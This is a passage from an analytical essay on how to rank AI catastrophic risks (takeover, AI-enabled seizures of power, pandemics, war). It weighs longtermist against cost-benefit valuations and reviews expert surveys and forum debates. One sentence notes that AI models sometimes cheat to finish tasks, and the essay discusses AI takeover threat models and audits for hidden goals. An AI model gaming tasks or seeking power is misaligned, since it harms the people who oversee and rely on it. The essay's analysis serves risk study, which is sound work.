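Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thinks the priority of reducing existential risk depends on how much others will spend on it. In the discussion of Lifland's post, he calculates that reducing the risk by one percentage point saves present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities if it costs less than $234 billion. He assumes a lower cost per life for those charities than Lifland does. The first percentage point might cost only $10 billion, but the next could cost $100 billion or more. Todd expects tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to be spent on this work over the coming decades, so an extra donation might achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first billion.

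Todd thinks existential risk is probably the top priority only for someone who values future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. That condition is easy to meet if humanity has a long future. But if the risk of extinction stays at 20 percent per century, we can expect only about 40 billion more lives, five times the number of people now alive.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing work on AI risk with different alternatives. In their cautious calculation, Shulman and Thornley value an American life at $7 million, about 1,500 times what Lifland says it costs to save a life through global health. A safety programme that saves lives for $100,000 each is therefore an excellent use of American tax money but a poor use of a donation that could go anywhere in the world. Alexander and Nanda are right that someone can have good reason to reduce AI risk without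 being a longtermist, but it is much less clear whether a donor who counts only present lives should put it first.

In a reply to Alexander, William MacAskill worries that any agreement between longtermists and other people would be fragile. People who join the cause because AI might kill them could decide that its benefits to them are worth the risk, and then push for faster progress. They would also have less reason to prevent a future in which AI obeys its makers but locks in bad values.

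### Would ordinary cost-benefit analysis be enough?

Shulman and Thornley think governments wouldn't need to adopt longtermism to remove most of the existential risk that longtermists want removed. A government would only have to fund every measure against catastrophes that passes a standard cost-benefit test, based on what its citizens would pay for their own safety.

Shulman and Thornley contrast the cost-benefit policy with a "strong longtermist policy", on which the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad. A government following the longtermist policy might pay scientists high salaries to stay out of slightly risky research, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this. Voters would soon remove that government, so Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should aim for the cost-benefit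 policy.

They give two reasons why the difference in existential risk would be small. First, the best ways of reducing it, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, also save present lives cheaply enough to pass the test. Second, additional measures would achieve less because each has less risk left to remove. For example, if there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, the total risk is 1 percent. If safer research would halve the first probability and better monitoring would halve the second, either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points. But if the government already has the monitoring, safer research would remove only 0.25 percentage points.

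The main exception is what Shulman and Thornley call "pure longtermist goods", which do little for people alive now but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their chief example is refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save very few people alive today, so it fails a test that counts only their lives. But many citizens care about future generations, and Shulman and Thornley think a cost-benefit analysis should include what people would pay to act on such moral commitments. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley consider enough for extensive refuges.

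They also want longtermists to commit to this limit in politics. Longtermists could try to persuade citizens to pay more, but should not lobby governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay. Otherwise people might reasonably fear that longtermists would sacrifice them for the future, and refuse to cooperate.

In the online discussion of Shulman and Thornley's chapter, Toby Ord objected that cost-benefit analysis would justify much less than they suggest. The United Kingdom has a fifth as many people as the United States and, by his estimate, its government values a life at about a fifth as much, so the programme would be about 25 times less worthwhile for Britain. Even in the United States, the *average* benefit only just exceeds the cost on their cautious figures, so any parts of the programme that are worse than average probably fail the test. A more modest programme would leave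 a larger gap between ordinary policy and longtermist policy.

Thornley replied that the published figures are very cautious, and that each measure might pass with more reasonable ones. This is a good answer for the United States, where the benefits are about 20 times the cost under the less cautious assumptions. Dividing by Ord's 25 gives a ratio of 0.8 for Britain, so the whole programme would still narrowly fail there. For smaller countries, Thornley suggested sharing the cost. Ord answered that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, and that relying on them weakens the claim that governments need nothing beyond cost-benefit analysis. Thornley agreed, but drew some hope from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer. Cost-benefit analysis suggested that it would be worthwhile for the United States alone, and even more so if other countries joined.

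Ord also disliked calling strong longtermist policies "democratically unacceptable". Voters elect leaders partly for their judgement, and we admire some leaders for moving ahead of public opinion on moral questions, as when slavery was ended. Ord thought "infeasible" would be a better word. Thornley agreed that speaking up for future people is not undemocratic, but maintained that a government would be wrong to go far beyond what the present generation is willing to pay for them. Ord thought hardly anyone was proposing that. Someone can believe that future people matter as much as we do and still think a government may impose only limited sacrifices.

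Both sides say little about lock-in, which matters more in the running example than refuges do. Refuges would help mainly after a pandemic or a war, which together account for less than 1 percent of the total lock-in score (or more if civilisation might not recover fully). An AI-enabled seizure of power accounts for 40 percent of the total, but a test that counts only deaths gives almost no reason to prevent it. The claim that cost-benefit analysis removes nearly as much existential risk as longtermism is therefore more convincing for extinction than for permanent dictatorship. A government could narrow this gap by including in its cost-benefit analysis what its citizens would pay to avoid living under a dictator.

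### Which risks are neglected?

Governments already have strong reasons to prevent mass deaths, as MacAskill argued in an online debate, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). If each life is valued at about $10 million, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all of them by 0.1 percentage points. MacAskill doesn't expect governments to spend that much, but thinks they will spend more as the dangers become obvious. Hardly anyone has a similar interest in how people use resources outside the solar system, so he expects work on the quality of the far future to stay neglected.

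Other participants doubted that one can extend the value of a life this way. Governments use that value to choose between small safety measures, and they spend far more per life saved on air safety than on preventing disease. If they never spend much on preventing catastrophes, private money for preventing mass deaths will remain more valuable than MacAskill expects.

AI-enabled seizures of power are a more immediate example of a neglected problem. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. *Extreme power concentration*, also from 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few dozen work to stop AI from concentrating power. As of September 2025, the only public grant round its author knew of was worth $4 million. By comparison, Shulman and Thornley put yearly spending on reducing catastrophic risks from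 AI at less than $100 million, based on a 2020 estimate that is almost certainly too low now.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people work on takeover and 40 on seizures of power, and that doubling the number of people removes the same share of either risk. Adding one person then increases the number working on seizures of power by a proportion 25 times larger than it would for takeover. Takeover's lock-in score is one and a half times as high, so by that score an extra person does about 17 times as much good working on seizures of power as on takeover. By expected deaths, an extra person does the same amount of good on either risk, because takeover has 25 times as many expected deaths.

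Both the assumption of equal progress per doubling and the figure of 40 are doubtful. Courts, legislatures, journalists and opposition parties all try to stop people from gaining too much power, although few of them focus on AI. Counting even a small part of their work would remove most of the 17-fold advantage.

A field can also be small because nobody knows what to do. MacAskill argues that this is a weak reason to avoid it. Ten years ago, he was sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover, but research and new organisations have since created many useful projects. This is some evidence that neglected problems can become tractable, but people are more likely to remember fields that succeeded than fields that made no progress.

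Work to prevent seizures of power could make them more likely. *Extreme power concentration* warns that publicising the danger could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power. Closer government oversight of AI companies might prevent a coup by an executive but make one by an official easier. 80,000 Hours ranks this among the world's most pressing problems, but for these reasons it advises most people to keep the problem in mind rather than work on it directly.

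Some projects reduce several risks at once. Audits for hidden goals in AI systems could reveal both a system that plans to take power for itself and one that a company has secretly made loyal to its chief executive. By the lock-in score, an audit programme that removed more than 0.6 percent of each risk would do more good than a project that removed 1 percent of takeover risk alone. A funder who asks only which of the four sources deserves the next dollar could miss such a programme.

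## Testing whether the ranking depends on ethics or on probabilities

Two people who disagree about whether AI takeover or an AI-assisted pandemic is the worse risk may have different values, or they may just have different probabilities in mind. One way to find out is to keep every probability fixed and change the valuation. Another is to keep the valuation fixed and change one probability until the order flips. The *break-even probability* is the point at which two sources have equal expected loss:

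break-even probability of A = probability of B × (loss if B happens ÷ loss if A happens)

For example, the pandemic has a 10 percent probability and kills 10 percent of people. A takeover kills 50 percent, so its break-even probability on the death count is 10% × (10% ÷ 50%), or 2 percent. The table gives the probability each source would need to match the pandemic.

| Source | Assumed probability | Break-even by deaths | Break-even with lost benefits | Break-even by lock-in score |
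|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 1% | 2% | 1.01% | 0.011% |
| AI-enabled seizure of power | 2% | none | 4.9% | 0.033% |
| AI-triggered war | 1% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

### When ethics decides the order

If the probability of takeover is above 2 percent, takeover ranks above the pandemic on all three valuations. If it is below about 0.01 percent, the pandemic ranks first on all three. The order of these two risks depends on ethics only when the probability is between those figures, as the assumed 1 percent is.

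Even if a seizure of power were certain to happen, it would kill 80 million people on average, the same as the pandemic's expected deaths. Someone who counts only deaths would therefore not rank it above the pandemic at any probability. If lost benefits are counted, a probability of about 5 percent is enough to rank it higher, and by the lock-in score about 0.03 percent is enough.

Takeover ranks above the seizure of power, whichever ethical view is used, as long as the probability of takeover is above 0.67 percent. A probability above 0.04 percent is enough when harm is measured by deaths, and above 0.41 percent when lost benefits are counted.

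All the thresholds in the table rise and fall with the pandemic's probability, which the running example sets high at 10 percent. If the pandemic's probability were 1 percent, takeover's break-even probability would be 0.2 percent by deaths and 0.001 percent by lock-in score. A takeover with a 1 percent probability would then rank first on every valuation, so whether ethics affects the ranking of this pair depends partly on the probabilities.

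Whether ethics decides the ranking also depends on how different the two catastrophes are. One takeover is 5 times as bad as one pandemic by deaths, and 900 times as bad by lock-in score. But if the biorisk experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament were right, there is a 3 percent chance of a pandemic catastrophe, and a third of such catastrophes would end in extinction. If each of the others killed a tenth of humanity, takeover's break-even probability would be 2.4 percent by deaths and 1.1 percent by lock-in score. The range of probabilities in which ethics decides the ranking would nearly disappear, because both events would do severe damage on both measures.

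People's probability estimates differ by far more than this. In the same tournament, the 5th percentile estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was below one in a million, and the 95th percentile was 37 percent, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. For most people with estimates near either end, ethics would not change how they rank takeover against the pandemic.

The break-even probabilities with lost benefits depend both on the ethical question of whether to count lost years and on a forecast of how many years people could lose. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, based on a survey from June and July 2026, the median expert expected American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly and 85 if it progresses slowly. These gains of 16 and 6 years are far smaller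 than the 1,400 years in the running example.

If good AI gave everyone just 10 extra years on top of their remaining 40, each pandemic victim would lose 50 years and each survivor of a takeover would lose 10. Takeover would then need a probability of 1.7 percent to match the pandemic, and a seizure of power would need about 20 percent. So two people who both count lost benefits could disagree about the seizure of power solely because they expect different things from medicine.

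### Similar values, different rankings

In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential risk work answered a survey about risks and priorities. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and half fell between 14 and 50 percent. The survey didn't ask about moral views, but most people at such an event probably care deeply about humanity's long-term future, so differences in values are unlikely to explain most of this spread.

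If AI takeover accounts for most of the risk the respondents reported, nearly all of them should rank it above the pandemic in the running example on any of the three valuations. But they did not all mean the same thing by disempowerment. One didn't count futures in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today were gone. Another put extinction below 10 percent and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, but not necessarily bad. So part of the 25 percent may cover outcomes that a longtermist would not count as a great loss.

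The survey also asked where the community working on existential risk should direct more or less effort. Forty-three of the 59, or 73 percent, wanted more effort on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On misaligned AI, the average answer leaned slightly towards less effort, but answers varied with when people expected AGI, which the survey defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less.

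This is good evidence that people with similar values can disagree about priorities for empirical reasons. Respondents also considered who else was working on each problem, so the result isn't a ranking by expected loss. One respondent wanted less attention on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, whereas those agencies might be a source of authoritarian risk.

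Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the sample. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, given them widely read memos promoting work on AI-enabled human takeover, and then polled them. The critic guessed that this group represented about 30 percent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another named several groups that also think about these risks, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of those groups were decently represented.

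One of the organisers accepted that there was some selection, but thought the effect of the memos was smaller than the critic suggested. Attendees' own votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and many people probably answered before reading them. The objection is a good reason not to treat the 73 percent as the view of AI safety researchers in general. It is a weaker objection to the split by AGI date, since people on both sides were selected in the same way and had access to the same memos.

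At the same summit, William MacAskill asked 16 people to rank nine areas by where they would assign a highly capable person who could work productively on any of them. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risk fifth. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably biased. Because the respondents came from the same event, his poll adds little independent support to the larger survey. He thinks part of the recent shift in priorities is a correction, because the effective altruism and AI safety communities still put perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentration of power.

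### Why longtermists changed their minds

Hutchinson's May 2026 post describes how priorities changed among people whose basic values had apparently stayed the same. A decade earlier, longtermists had mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone, and it seemed plausible that AI systems would not understand human goals at all. Models can now infer what people want from a short, vague request, and when they go wrong, their aims are often easy to recognise, as when they cheat to finish a task. This could make a takeover by AI with completely alien goals less likely.

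The risk of a seizure of power may be highest when AI progresses at a moderate speed. If AI went from nearly useless to superintelligent within days, hardly anyone would have time to plan how to control it. If progress were very slow, governments could adapt. At a moderate speed, a few people have time to plan how to use AI to take power, but governments may not have time to stop them. Someone could therefore come to rank a seizure of power above an AI takeover purely because of new evidence about the pace of AI. In the running example, a seizure ranks higher by lock-in score once it is more than three times as likely as a takeover.

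Hutchinson remains unsure whether the two risks are comparable, because of a strong intuition that the effects of most actions fade over time. Whether they do is also mainly an empirical question. Two longtermists who agree completely about what would make a future good can still disagree about whether a dictatorship would last for a million years.

In reply, MacAskill estimated a less than 1 percent chance of an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He thinks there is a more than 50 percent chance of an event by then that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation, though the chance is lower if only predictable effects count. Anyone who accepts these estimates has reason to consider risks other than extinction without changing their ethics.

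Some of the change may have little to do with evidence. Hutchinson suggests that people may emphasise concentration of power because it unites a larger coalition than extinction does. Hutchinson also worries about having deferred to the "general zeitgeist" without fully understanding the reasons for it.

### What larger surveys measure

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts assessed 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the group's answers and reasons and could revise their own. The table shows the five risks they rated most severe on average if governments and companies add no new safeguards.

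| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The averages are too close together to rank the risks with much confidence. The scale also obscures the ethical question, because it counts more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses and authoritarian lock-in all as "catastrophic". Suppose one risk has a 20 percent chance of killing a million people and another has a 20 percent chance of locking in a dictatorship without killing anyone. They get the same score for catastrophic harm, although the first is much worse by death count and the second by longtermist valuation. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in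 might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The study shows how much an assumption about policy can change the estimates. If governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics falls from about 17 percent to 7 percent, while the chance from centralisation of power falls only from 18 percent to 11 percent. The gap between the two grows from about one percentage point to four without any change in values.

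In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent. About 4 percent named alignment and control, and about 4 percent named concentration of power. O'Donovan and colleagues think surveys that ask for probabilities hide how uncertain researchers are and how much their views vary.

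But a researcher's single greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think other risks are. Someone could put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about criminals using AI next year. An earlier survey, in 2023, asked AI researchers about the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 percent. The 3 percent therefore doesn't show that most researchers consider existential risk negligible, and AI has advanced a great deal since they answered.

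Estimates can depend even more on who is asked than on which question they are asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members at a Harvard event on existential risk from AI gave a median answer of about 50 percent to a similar question before the event began. They had chosen to attend, and the wording and date also differed from those of the 2023 survey.

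Polls of the public mostly measure worry too. Anthropic (2026) found that 64 percent of Americans worried about job loss, and that they mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll of countries from Japan to Nigeria in which loss of human control was among the most common concerns, along with job loss and misuse. Clearer Thinking found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest among 16 concerns. These three can do harm without killing anyone, so many people probably care about more than the number of deaths. But a poll about worry can't show how they would weigh a dictatorship against a pandemic.

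The survey of national security professionals came closer to separating values from probabilities, because it asked both how likely a catastrophe was and what level of risk was acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that 40 percent of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050. Of those who answered both questions, 61 percent estimated the risk to be at or above the level they would accept. If two people give the same probability but only one finds it acceptable, better estimates of that probability won't settle their disagreement. They may have different values, but they may also expect different benefits from AI.

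### Does the far future change any decisions?

Lundgren and Kudlek (2024), in *What we owe (to) the present*, doubt that the far future can be a "difference-maker" in moral decisions. They mainly argue against strong longtermism, which they describe as the view that the far future is the key priority. In a discussion of the paper, Lundgren explained that they don't deny that we can do things that are good for the future, but think we can recognise such things as good without looking that far ahead. Abolishing slavery, for example, was clearly right because of what it did for people at the time and for the next few generations.

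This is true of takeover and the pandemic if takeover's probability is above 2 percent, because takeover then ranks first by deaths alone. But with the probabilities in the running example, ranking by lock-in score instead of deaths reverses the order of three of the six pairs. Takeover and the seizure of power both move above the pandemic, and the seizure also moves above the war.

Lundgren and Kudlek could answer that a few generations are enough to produce these changes. Suppose 100 million people are born each year, and the shares of long-run value lost in the running example also apply to their lives. If we count each life's worth of lost value as one death and add it to the deaths of people alive now, the expected losses are:

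| Source | People alive now | People alive now and 200 years of births |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 40 million | 220 million |
| AI-enabled seizure of power | 1.6 million | 122 million |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 80 million | 82 million |
| AI-triggered war | 16 million | 16 million |

The order in the last column is the same as the order by lock-in score. Takeover ranks above the pandemic after about 45 years of births, and the seizure of power ranks above it after about 133. This assumes that births recover soon after a pandemic. If they stayed a tenth lower for more than about 40 years, the pandemic would still rank above the seizure of power after 200 years.

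Lundgren and Kudlek are largely right if the far future means millions of years from now, but less clearly right if it starts in about a century, where Greaves and MacAskill set the boundary. Either way, future generations make a difference that valuing only the present generation would leave out.

The value placed on the far future can also affect where money should go when it doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose again that $1 billion would remove either 5 percent of the pandemic risk or 1 percent of the takeover risk. Measured by deaths, spending it on takeover does more good only if takeover's probability is above 10 percent, while measured by the lock-in score, the threshold is about 0.06 percent. Someone who puts takeover at 5 percent should rank it first on every valuation, but where they should spend the money still depends on which valuation they choose.

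Lundgren and Kudlek's main objection concerns cases like this, where the far future does make a difference. They argue that strong longtermism would permit, and perhaps require, harming people in the present and near future. With takeover at the original 1 percent, moving the $1 billion from the pandemic to takeover gives up 3.6 million expected lives among people alive today. Failing to save someone isn't the same as harming them, but many people would still find that too many lives to give up to lower the expected loss of the future's value by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

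Toby Ord replied that recommending the same things as ordinary morality is no objection to longtermism. If supporters of other theories now agree that existential risks deserve far more attention, he would count that as a success, because most of them had neglected these risks before. This is a reasonable defence of longtermists' practical influence, but it doesn't answer Lundgren and Kudlek's question about whether the far future is needed to justify work on these risks.

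### Mistakes that distort a ranking

People sometimes mistakenly measure the harm from one source against a world where AI goes well and the harm from another against a world without advanced AI. In the running example, the average person loses 13.8 years to takeover by the first baseline and 0.4 years to the pandemic by the second. Takeover then looks about 35 times as bad, although the pandemic is slightly worse if both are compared with AI going well. The baselines are mixed if the calculation assigns a loss of 1,400 years to one person and 40 years to another of the same age who dies in the same year.

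Someone who equates longtermism with preventing extinction will give takeover a score of zero whenever everyone survives, even if humans never regain control.

The size of a risk is also easy to confuse with the value of doing more about it. The leaders surveyed in February 2026 leaned slightly towards less effort on misaligned AI, but this does not show that they think takeover is unlikely, because they were asked how to change the current allocation of effort. The question was also ambiguous, since some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget while others may have wanted to expand work on everything.

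A discount rate can look like a technical assumption but contain an ethical view. If there is a 20 percent risk of extinction per century, people a century from now have only an 80 percent chance of existing, which has the same effect as discounting their welfare by about 0.22 percent a year. Someone else might choose the same rate because they care less about people who live later. Beard and Kaczmarek defend such a preference on moral grounds, including equality and special duties, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. Evidence that extinction is becoming less likely is a reason to lower a rate based on extinction risk, but not one based on caring less about later people. If an analyst can't say what evidence would change the rate, it probably contains an ethical judgement.

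A single figure for an uncertain death toll can make a break-even probability look far more precise than it is. Suppose a takeover is equally likely to kill 5 percent or 95 percent of people. The average is 50 percent, so takeover still needs a 2 percent probability to match the pandemic by deaths. But if we learned that the toll would be 5 percent, the required probability would rise to 20 percent, and if we learned that it would be 95 percent, the required probability would fall to 1.05 percent. (Averaging these two thresholds gives about 10.5 percent, which is wrong because the deaths have to be averaged first.) Someone who gives takeover a 5 percent probability should rank it above the pandemic for now, but should reverse the order if they learn that the toll would be the lower one.
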